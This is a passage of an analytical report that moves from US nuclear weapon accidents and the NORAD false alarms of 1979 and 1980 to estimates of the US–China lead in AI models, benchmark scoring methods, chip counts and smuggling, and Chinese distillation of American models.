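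There was a serious argument for his position. A jammed lock would disable one bomb, but if a Soviet strike destroyed the headquarters that held the codes, locks could disable the whole force. In the years of the supposed missile gap, such a strike looked more likely than it was. This alarmist error about the Soviet Union made locks look dangerous, and an optimistic error about accidents and misuse also made them look unnecessary. Carlson saw that even a commander who cared only about readiness had reason to want safer bombs, because an accidental nuclear explosion could turn the public and allies against the American nuclear force or be mistaken for the start of a war.

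After Goldsboro, SAC kept armed bombers in the air until 1968, after two more had crashed, near Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in January 1968. The government then set a safety standard for its whole arsenal of ten thousand weapons or more. The chance of an accidental nuclear detonation was to be no greater than one in a million a year. But in the mid-1970s a Sandia review found that nobody could calculate how unsafe a weapon was in some kinds of accident. The review eventually named four types of weapon that needed urgent attention.

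### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

A government can also lose control of nuclear weapons by deliberately using them in response to false information. By the 1970s the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) combined satellite and radar data in a computer network in Colorado and sent warnings to SAC and the Pentagon. On 9 November 1979 their screens showed a large Soviet missile attack. Software that simulated an attack to test the computers had somehow fed into the live display. Ten fighters took off. The aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war also took off, but he was not aboard. Other warning systems showed no launches, and the alert ended.

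Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, received a call at three in the morning reporting an attack by 250 missiles, then a second that raised the number to 2,200. He was about to wake the president when a third call told him it was a false alarm. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) dates the calls to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates them to 3 June 1980. The story comes from Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, who blamed exercise tapes in the computer. That explanation fits the November date better.

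Test data entered the warning system as if it were real twice more, on 5 and 6 March 1980, once because of a computer error and once because an operator set a switch wrongly. Staff recognised both mistakes quickly. On 7 March William Perry, then an under secretary of defense, reported the "good news" that the established test procedures would "preclude any false alert". His memo appears in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980).

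Three months later, on 3 and 6 June, NORAD reported missiles that did not exist. Perry had been writing about tests, so these alarms, which came from faulty equipment, do not strictly refute him. NORAD's computers constantly sent routine messages giving the number of missiles detected, normally 000. A failing 46-cent chip changed some of the zeros to twos, so SAC saw reports of two missiles and then 200. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023), which reconstructs the June events from declassified documents, notes that official accounts differ in places.

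Harold Brown, the defense secretary, was more careful than the officials of 1958. He told Carter to expect further false alerts from other faults, but assured him that "human safeguards", the people who read the data, left "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken". That assurance assumed the operators would never fail. Marshall Shulman, an adviser at the State Department, wrote after the November alarm that such alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

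The staff caught every error, and they had learned something by June, when NORAD launched no fighters. But calm conditions helped them. If a Soviet missile test had coincided with the faulty messages, or the alarm had come during a confrontation, the other sensors might not have reassured them so quickly.

### Normal accidents or high reliability?

Whether these episodes are frightening or reassuring depends partly on a dispute about organisations. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. Their parts can interact in ways nobody has foreseen, and one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to intervene. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, not because they are frequent.

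Researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control were more hopeful, having found organisations that ran dangerous technologies with very few serious accidents. Their leaders put safety first and paid for backups. Crews trained constantly and had authority to act when they saw a problem, and the organisations learned from small mistakes before they became large ones. If nuclear forces work like this, each false alarm should leave the system safer.

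The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear forces. He had thought these forces were a strong case for the high-reliability view, since they had money, discipline and an excellent safety record. But he found many more close calls than that view would predict, and concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better.

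He argues that backups can create new dangers. SAC kept a B-52 flying over the warning radar at Thule so that, if the radar went silent, the crew could report whether the Soviet Union had attacked it. In 1968, a B-52 on this duty crashed there carrying hydrogen bombs. If one had exploded and destroyed the radar, headquarters would have lost contact with both the station and the bomber monitoring it, and the accident would have looked like a Soviet attack. The false alarm of November 1979 came from software for testing the warning system, and at Goldsboro the cords attached to the safety pins pulled the pins out.

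Sagan also doubts that military organisations learn as well as the high-reliability researchers hope. Officials are judging the safety of their own organisation, and an honest report of a near miss can damage a career or a programme, so they prefer to blame minor faults. After the false alarms they blamed a chip or a wrong tape, although the more serious fault was a design in which a single cheap part could trigger an attack warning.

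Defenders of the high-reliability view can read much of the same evidence as showing that the safeguards worked. The best way to judge between the two readings is to check how many independent safeguards remained and whether anyone had planned for them. Several remained during the false alarms of June 1980. Satellites and radars showed no attack, and trained people compared their readings with the computer's messages, as planned. At Goldsboro, one bomb had a single switch left as a safeguard, and the other bomb's switch had turned to "armed". By this test, Sagan is more convincing about the bombs than about the June alarms, though the alarms would have looked worse in a crisis.

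The strongest evidence for the optimists is that no accidental or unauthorized nuclear explosion is known to have occurred in more than eighty years, although states have built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons. In the serious accident at Palomares, conventional explosives in some of the bombs detonated and scattered plutonium without causing a nuclear explosion. Designers had been working to ensure that an explosion starting at one point in a bomb would not set off a nuclear one. Luck alone is a poor explanation for a record this long, and anyone who predicted in 1961 that an accidental nuclear explosion was nearly certain by 2026 would have been wrong.

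Eighty years without an accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosion is evidence that the risk was not very high, but the record is too short to show that it was tiny. If the chance of an explosion had been 1 per cent every year, there would still have been a 45 per cent chance of such a record (0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 0.45). Even a constant risk of 3.7 per cent a year would produce one about one time in twenty. In the mid-1970s officials nevertheless cited the absence of any accidental detonation as a reason to study the problem further and improve the weapons gradually, which disturbed the experts at Sandia. Their standard was a risk of one in a million a year, and confirming that with 95 per cent confidence from experience alone would take about three million years without an accidental detonation.

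## Estimates of the American lead in AI models, 2023 to 2026

Estimates of the American lead in AI are easier to check than nuclear accident rates, because Chinese developers release new models every few months and outsiders can test them. Three releases are especially useful for checking the estimates. DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in January 2025, and V4 in April 2026. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Before R1, several prominent estimates put the American lead at years when it was months. Several commentators said right after Kimi K3's release that the lead had disappeared, though it was still four or five months.

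The best long-run estimate comes from the research group Epoch AI, which finds that every frontier model since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14 months. Others have looked at much the same models and reported gaps of 3 per cent, a few weeks or nine months. Much of the disagreement comes from how they measure the gap.

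### How CAISI and Epoch score a model

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, compares AI models using a method that examiners developed to compare students who took different exams. It treats each model as a student and each task as a question. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ−δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts any number into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI observes only which tasks each model solved, so it estimates all the abilities and difficulties together by finding the values that best fit the results.

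Under this formula the odds of success are e^(θ−δ), so the difference between two models' abilities determines the ratio of their odds on any task. CAISI reports ability on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times V4's (10^(460/400)). Each score has a margin of error of 28 points either way, so the true ratio is probably between 11 and 18. To express the gap in time, CAISI compared V4 with older American models and found it most similar to GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

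Epoch's Capabilities Index works in a similar way but uses scores on whole tests instead of single tasks. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) that Epoch estimates each test's difficulty and its slope, which is how sharply the test separates models of similar ability. A test that barely separates them has little influence on the result. CAISI's simpler version assumes that every task separates models equally well. Epoch fixes its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

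Both methods describe a model with one number, which hides differences between subjects. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) rated the Chinese model equal overall to an American model released six months earlier, but equal in cybersecurity to one released only four months earlier.

### A few per cent or several months

Leaderboards usually make the gap look small. Rogelberg (2026) reported in April that Stanford's annual AI Index found China had nearly closed the gap on Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from 9 per cent in May and 10 to 15 per cent over the year before, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 per cent, the lowest on record.

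Such figures are compatible with a lag of many months, because a percentage gap depends heavily on how hard the tasks are. The table below applies CAISI's formula to its scores for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4, using four made-up tasks.

| Difficulty of the task | GPT-5.5 succeeds | DeepSeek V4 succeeds | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 99.0% | 1 |
| 400 | 99.3% | 90.9% | 8 |
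| 1000 | 81.7% | 24.0% | 58 |
| 1800 | 4.3% | 0.3% | 4 |

The difference in ability is the same in every row. Two models will score nearly the same on a leaderboard made up mostly of tasks that both can do or that neither can.

In CAISI's results, GPT-5.5 led V4 by more on tests that few outsiders had seen than on a public one. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-5.5 scored 96 per cent and V4 scored 90. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite programs in another language, GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent and V4 scored 44. On a set of abstract puzzles that few outsiders had seen, the scores were 79 and 46 per cent.

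One explanation, probably a partial one, is that developers can prepare a model for public tests, deliberately or not, but not for private ones. But V4 also scored only 32 per cent, against 71 for GPT-5.5, on a difficult set of cybersecurity exercises that CAISI describes as public. A test's difficulty therefore matters as well as its secrecy, and CAISI's results do not separate the two.

Percentages can also mislead because a scale's zero point is arbitrary. On Epoch's index, the version of GPT-4 released in March 2023 scores about 126, only 16 per cent below the 150 scored by GPT-5, which came out 29 months later. A gap of 3 per cent therefore doesn't necessarily mean near equality. Comparing it with the gap on the same scale between two models known to be a year apart gives a better sense of its size.

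The choice of tests can decide the result of a comparison between models. Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 tests, and it beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12. Scaling01 notes that 24 of the 35 tests covered vision or agentic work (multi-step tasks with tools), and that none covered cybersecurity, biology or advanced mathematics. When Epoch ran its own hard mathematics test, Kimi K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

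### From points to months

A model's lag in months is its gap in index points divided by the rate of progress. If the best American models gain 14 points a year, a Chinese model that is 7 points behind is six months behind. If they gain 28 points a year, it is three months behind. So if American progress doubles in speed, the Chinese lag can stay at six months while the gap in ability doubles from 7 points to 14.

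The conversion between months and points is unstable even in Epoch AI's own figures. In October 2025 Epoch reported that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months, or about 7 points. In May 2026 it put the lag since January at four months, or 8 points. These figures imply annual rates of gain of 28 and 24 points, compared with a long-run frontier trend of about 15. Progress comes in jumps, so its speed over a few months can differ a lot from the trend.

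Epoch also re-estimates all its scores as new results arrive, so the size of a point can differ between editions of the index. In October 2025 it described 7 points as similar to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, but in a later set of scores those two models are about 3 points apart.

The lag also changes between releases. Four leading Chinese models released between July and December 2025 all score between 144.6 and 145.3 on Epoch's index. Over the same months, the best American score rose from about 147 to 154. The Chinese lag therefore grew by roughly a month every month, although Chinese companies kept releasing models. When CAISI tested one of the four, Kimi K2 Thinking, it also found only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model. Estimates depend on when they are made, because the lag is shortest on the day of a strong Chinese release and grows until the next one. This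 probably explains part of Epoch's range of four to 14 months.

Scaling01 distinguishes two gaps that people often confuse. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. They are equal only if both sides move at the same speed. Suppose a Chinese model is 7 points behind the American frontier, which has been gaining 14 points a year, while Chinese models gain 10. The backward gap is six months, but the forward gap is more than eight. Nearly all published estimates measure the backward gap, because that requires only records of past models. A government needs the forward gap to know how much time it has, but that gap is a forecast and much less certain.

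For Kimi K3 these choices produced lags from six weeks to eleven months:

| How scaling01 measured Kimi K3 in July 2026 | Lag |
|---|---|
| Backward, on the Artificial Analysis index | About 1.5 months |
| Backward, on the same index, using smoothed trends | 2.9 months |
| Backward, on Epoch's index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Backward, on Epoch's index, using smoothed trends | 6.1 months |
| Forward, to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from the trends of single Chinese companies | 8.6 to 8.8 months |
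| Forward, to match Mythos Preview, from the overall Chinese trend | 11 months |

Agent tasks and short coding problems then made up 58 per cent of the weight in the index from Artificial Analysis, a testing firm. Scaling01 treats that index as a measure of everyday usefulness and prefers Epoch's as a measure of general ability. That preference is reasonable, but the Epoch-style score for Kimi K3 was scaling01's own preliminary calculation from a handful of tests, with a 90 per cent interval from 154 to 158. Smoothed trends can also hide a real leap, and if Kimi K3 was one, the last figure in each pair of backward estimates is too long.

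Most estimates also count from the day a company released its model, though companies sometimes have a model before they release it. In spring 2026, a contributor to the forum thread *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* argued that the gap was under two months, because Kimi K2.6 had overtaken a two-month-old Anthropic model on the Artificial Analysis index. Another estimate in the thread is about six months, which allows for a stronger model that Anthropic was already using internally.

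### Years ahead: estimates before DeepSeek R1

*As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reports that some experts put the United States three years or more ahead after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) describes a past lag of up to five years. In May 2024 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, said the United States was two or three years ahead. The longest gap Epoch has measured is 14 months, so all of these estimates were optimistic errors, and the shortest was at least ten months too long.

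Optimistic estimates of the American lead were easier to excuse in 2023 than in 2024. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4 led all American and Chinese rivals for about a year after March 2023. No later model has led for much more than three months. An expert in 2023 could reasonably expect GPT-4's lead to last. By May 2024, however, other American companies had caught up with OpenAI, which was evidence that a follower did not need three years to do so.

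OpenAI's own estimate was more accurate. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the company had told senior US officials it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. DeepSeek's R1, which was about as capable as OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, appeared in January 2025, a little over four months after OpenAI released a preview of o1. That was near the early end of OpenAI's range. The newspaper nevertheless describes officials and researchers as caught off guard, partly because DeepSeek seemed to have spent so little. They might have been less surprised if they had taken OpenAI's estimate as a forecast that somebody would match o1 by the spring.

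Forum writers made vaguer claims, which are harder to score. In 2025 a post on the forum LessWrong, *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, collected several of them. Connor Leahy, who campaigns on the dangers of AI, said on a podcast around 2023 that there was "no appreciable risk" from non-Western countries. Another writer said that China had neither the resources nor the interest to race to human-level AI. The post argued that such predictions had all underestimated China and that hardly anyone had admitted it.

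Leahy replied that he had been describing the situation at the time, when only American companies were driving the race, and that others had since joined. His statement holds up fairly well as a description of 2023, but it was a clear optimistic error as a guide to policy for the next few years. Other commenters objected, more convincingly, that many of the quoted claims were about whether China wanted to race, while R1 was evidence only that a Chinese company could follow closely. The post's examples were also selected for being wrong.

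### What Chinese developers said about themselves

Chinese executives have often been more modest about China's progress than the American commentators who fear it. In April 2024 Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, said that China was about two years behind. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that a Chinese company had at most a 20 per cent chance of overtaking the leading American laboratories within three to five years. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, now called Z.ai, said at the same event that the gap might be widening.

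Tsai overestimated the American lead, as Schmidt did a month later. Nobody can score Lin's forecast before 2029. Kimi K3 does not refute it, because Lin was talking about overtaking, and a company can stay four months behind for years without overtaking.

Chinese companies' own results suggest a shorter lag than CAISI's evaluations do, with DeepSeek's putting V4 two months behind and CAISI's putting it eight months behind. In June 2026 Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, the latter then less than three weeks old. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding. But it scored 42 per cent on PortBench, compared with 61 per cent for Opus 4.8, and CAISI found it significantly weaker on that benchmark than even Opus 4.6, released in February.

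These companies may all have reported accurate numbers. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond and Z.ai's results on two public tests. A developer can report accurate scores and still make a model look six months newer than it is by choosing favorable tests.

CAISI's estimate rests on only a small number of tests, and CAISI itself built two of the hardest for V4. Epoch's average lag for open-weight models since January 2026 was four months, compared with CAISI's eight months for V4, but Epoch measured the best open-weight model at each date, while CAISI measured a single model. For spring 2026, a range of four to eight months is safer than either number alone. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, quoted by AEI, a Washington think tank, gave a good summary that spring when he said that people generally considered China about seven months behind.

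### Kimi K3 and the announcements of parity

Early in July 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese laboratories were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier", according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. About a week later, on 16 July, Moonshot announced Kimi K3. It came first in Arena's ranking for building web pages, and Artificial Analysis ranked it third, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

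The next day Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said that America's commanding lead was gone. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that the gap, once six to eight months, had shrunk to something like "a matter of weeks". Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a technology adviser to the White House, warned that the United States was in danger of losing the race. The headline of Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI* (2026) claimed that China had overtaken the United States, but the article said only that China was closing the gap quickly, and noted that the Commerce Department still thought the United States was ahead.

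Others were more careful. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, judged that the gap had shrunk to perhaps three to five months, from an earlier, debated estimate of six to nine. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Moonshot is Chinese But Its AI Models Are From Another Planet* said that China had caught up but that Anthropic and OpenAI remained slightly ahead, so "caught up" evidently meant "close behind". An opinion piece summarised by OODA Loop called Kimi K3 a good model below the frontier.

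Outside evidence followed within a week. Scaling01 calculated a lag of four to five months. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest American models in cybersecurity, but above GLM-5.2. Lambert's range was therefore about right, and the claims of parity were alarmist errors, although they were true of one skill, web design, and nearly true of everyday usefulness.

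The commentators had some excuse, since the model was a day old and Artificial Analysis had ranked it independently of Moonshot. But they knew CAISI had recently found that a lag estimated at two months was eight months, because Axios mentioned the eight-month figure in the same article. They could easily have waited a week. Fedasiuk himself told Chow a few days later, "I don’t think anybody truly knows what’s going on."

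The table scores the main claims from the American point of view.

| Date | Claimed Chinese lag | Best measurement | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | Three years or more (experts cited by Chow) | At most 14 months since 2023 | Optimistic by 22 months or more |
| April and May 2024 | Two years (Tsai), two or three years (Schmidt) | At most 14 months | Optimistic by 10 months or more |
| Before R1 | Four to six months (OpenAI, about all competitors) | About four months for R1 | Small |
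| Spring 2026 | About seven months (Mahmood) | Four to eight months | None |
| Spring 2026 | Under two months (forum writer) | Four to eight months | Alarmist by two to six months |
| April 2026 | About two months (implied by DeepSeek's results) | Eight months for V4 | Alarmist by six months |
| July 2026 | None, or weeks (Axios, Fedasiuk) | Four to five months for Kimi K3 | Alarmist by three to five months |
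| July 2026 | Three to five months (Lambert) | Four to five months for Kimi K3 | None |

SemiAnalysis is missing from the table because it gave no number. Its claim looked wrong for a few weeks, but it has held so far because no Chinese model has yet reached the top of Epoch's index. The optimistic errors in the table are much larger in months than the alarmist ones, partly because an estimate can overstate a five-month lag by any amount but can't understate it by much. Proportionally, the people who announced parity were at least as wrong as Schmidt.

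### November and December 2026

In September, a Johns Hopkins researcher called the gap "narrow and fragile" in the Associated Press's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). On 27 November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. Between those dates, the American models and one of the main yardsticks both changed.

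Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of its index on 27 October. According to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), a commentary published on a Chinese business site, the firm raised the weight of tests with unpublished questions or answers from 45 to 60 per cent and gave complex agent tasks a weight of 55 per cent. On one new test of independent scientific research, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63 per cent and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 13 per cent.

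By 8 December, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held the ten highest places. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, was twelfth with 47. This gap of 18 points was up from 4 in January, but the January figure comes from the old tests. On the new tests, the gap grew from 12 points to 18 in a little over a month, as the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one. At least six points of the increase since January therefore reflect new models. The other eight combine real change with the effect of harder tests, and Huxiu gives no way to separate the two.

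The 18 points do not translate directly into months. In December the best Chinese model still scored 11 points lower than the best American model had in late October, so the lag on this index was longer than six weeks. Calculating how much longer would require the scores of older American models on the same tests.

Epoch's index gives a better idea of how long the lead is. Fable 5 scored 160 on its release in June. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record 174 for Fable 5.2, which was above the earlier trend. The American frontier had gained 14 points in five months, about as much as it had previously gained in a year. A Chinese model that scored 160 in early December would be 14 points behind the record. At the earlier pace, that gap would mean a lag of about a year, but the actual lag would be six months, because Fable 5 had reached the same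 score in June.

In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier in cybersecurity. Together with Ahmed's upper figure of nine months, this suggests a lag of roughly six to nine months at the end of 2026, longer than in July and close to the average since 2023. This range is less certain than the summer figures because nobody had yet published an Epoch score for the newest Chinese models.

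Scaling01's trend lines from July can be used to test the forward gap. On the Artificial Analysis index, they projected that Moonshot would overtake Anthropic in February 2027 and that China would overtake the United States late that year, which looks much less likely after the autumn. On Epoch's index, they projected that a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best model of April 2026, between 28 December 2026 and 18 June 2027.

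## Behind the model lead: chips, copying and unreleased systems

Two countries can have equally good AI models and still differ greatly in strength. Running a model takes compute, as training does, so the country with more chips can run more copies. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) made this argument a few months after DeepSeek's R1. American companies used only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models, so China could train good models with much less total compute, but it could not deploy AI as widely or try as many research ideas.

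Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. That figure also does not measure how much of the Chinese models' ability came from American models, or account for what either side has not released. The true American lead could therefore be larger or smaller than the gap between public models.

### Counting chips

Analysts usually measure compute in H100-equivalents, named after a chip that the American company Nvidia began shipping in 2022. In 2025 RAND estimated that 77 per cent of AI compute was in the United States and 12 per cent in China. Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country* reached a similar result by adding up large clusters of chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) instead traced who had bought the chips, and found a much smaller Chinese share. The highest-profile recent figure is from *Can the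 US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), published by the research organisation Forethought.

| Estimate | Date | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, all compute | May 2025 | 77% | 12% | About 6 to 1 |
| Epoch AI, large clusters | May 2025 | About 75% | 15% | 5 to 1 |
| Epoch AI, chips owned | End of 2025 | Over 70% (five companies only) | Just over 5% | About 14 to 1 |
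| Parrack, AI compute | October 2026 | No share given | No share given | About 9 to 1 |

The estimates differ partly because China's share has been falling and partly because they count different chips. The 14 to 1 estimate leaves out chips smuggled into China and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

The world's AI compute grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, a country with a ninth of its rival's compute will have as much as the rival has now in less than two years (log 9 ÷ log 3.3 ≈ 1.8). If its stock only doubles each year, that will take a little over three years.

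China is further behind in producing AI chips than in its stock of them. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 6 million. Huawei's flagship chip has about a seventh of the computing speed of Nvidia's B300, so the total computing power of Huawei's output would be roughly 25 times smaller. They expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030, because American export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China.

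The ratio of 25 is uncertain because it depends on how chips are converted into H100 equivalents. It implies that a B300 equals about 3.5 H100s, but another Epoch post puts the figure at 2.5. That post also rates Huawei's older 910C chip at 0.76 of an H100, which is higher than the new flagship's one half. With those conversions, the ratio would be about 13. Chips differ in which kinds of calculation they do fast, so no single conversion rate between them is correct.

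*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) used satellite photographs to estimate the computing capacity of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye measured the cooling units on four buildings to work out how much heat these could remove, and hence how much power the servers could draw. They then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. They estimated that the three buildings already running held about 81,000 H100-equivalents (90 per cent interval: 36,000 to 141,000), or 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. In a broad search, they found only two Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

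Photographs cannot show which chips a building contains, and this helps explain the wide interval. But cooling towers are hard to hide, and a secret Chinese data center the size of Colossus would have to remove hundreds of megawatts of heat. It would be much harder to hide than the missile that the US Air Force wrongly suspected was inside a Siberian tower.

### What officials said China could make

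Since 2022, the United States has restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Generations of chipmaking are labelled in nanometres, with smaller numbers meaning denser chips, and the rules aimed to hold Chinese factories at around 14 nanometres. On 29 August 2023, while Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, was visiting China, Huawei began selling a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. Three weeks later, Raimondo told a House committee that the government had no evidence that China could make such chips "at scale".

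This may have described the evidence accurately, but it was a poor guide to what came next. Cottier and Bye estimate that by March 2026 Huawei had sold about 1.5 million of its 910B and 910C chips, both of the same 7-nanometre generation. SMIC did not make all of them, since Huawei also used parts from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that leads the industry, as AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* notes. Raimondo also had some warning. In July 2022 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, had found a 7-nanometre SMIC chip in a Bitcoin-mining machine, so the only doubt was whether SMIC could make such chips at scale.

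Raimondo was more accurate about quality when she said in an April 2024 television interview that the phone's chip was years behind American ones. TSMC had been mass-producing 7-nanometre chips since 2018, and Somala and Bye still find a four-year lag in chip performance.

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. According to figures from the market research firm IDC, cited in AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), Huawei shipped more than 300,000 in the first half of 2025 alone. Some of these probably came from stock or contained TSMC parts, so Kessler's estimate may have been more accurate for Chinese production than for Huawei's deliveries. He also warned Congress against a false sense of security, but anyone who planned around his number would have greatly underestimated those deliveries.

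David Sacks erred the other way that month, when he put China only one and a half to two years behind in chip design. His estimate left out manufacturing, and a good design still produces a slow chip if SMIC cannot print it densely enough. Sacks was arguing for selling more American chips abroad, and a small lead supports that policy because it makes export controls look futile. Kessler was responsible for the controls, and a low estimate of Chinese output made them look effective.

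### Smuggled and rented chips

Many advanced AI chips have reached China despite export controls. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers brought in more than 450,000 in 2024 and 2025. Trade records also suggest smuggling. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, points out that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in those years, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. Two countries' records can differ for innocent reasons, but a gap of about $3 billion is hard to explain that way.

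SemiAnalysis gives a higher figure in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), which reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts OpenAI's compute in 2025 at 1.7 million H100-equivalents, running on 1.9 gigawatts. At the same efficiency, 1.5 gigawatts would be about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, more than the total of about a million that Epoch counted as Chinese-owned at the end of 2025.

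Chinese companies can also rent chips in foreign data centres. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts this rented compute at a million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, concludes that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. One Singaporean company, Megaspeed, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese customers, and American authorities also suspect it of smuggling. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had insisted for years that there was no evidence of smuggling, while lobbying to sell more chips to China.

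If Grunewald is right, China's share at the end of 2025 was nearly 10 per cent rather than 5, and the ratio of the five American companies to China was about 7 to 1 rather than 14 to 1. Parrack's 9 to 1 lies between these and is a reasonable central figure, but it needs a wide range because counting hidden chips can halve the ratio.

Both American controls and Beijing's own import policy limit Chinese compute. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. The H200 computes about as fast as the H100, so this stockpile equals more than half of Epoch's count of Chinese-owned compute at the end of 2025. If Beijing approved the imports, much of the stockpile could arrive within months.

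### Training on a rival's answers

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. If the answers include reasoning steps or an agent's actions, the developer's model learns those too. The developer still has to train a capable model first, but distillation provides worked examples that would have been expensive to make.

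Chinese developers do train their models on the outputs of American ones. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents, which describe increasingly sophisticated ways of using those outputs. American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of the practice, though analysts quoted by Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, think efficiency explains part of their progress. Prominent American developers also build products on Chinese open-weight models, according to Hsiao (2026) in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*.

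The most detailed numbers come from Anthropic, which says that Chinese companies used fraudulent accounts to query its Claude models. SCSP, a Washington think tank, collects Anthropic's counts in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026): more than 28.8 million exchanges by operators linked to Alibaba, 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. No independent party has checked these counts, and Anthropic has a stake in the matter. In *2028 AI leadership*, it asks the government to act against distillation and tighten export controls.

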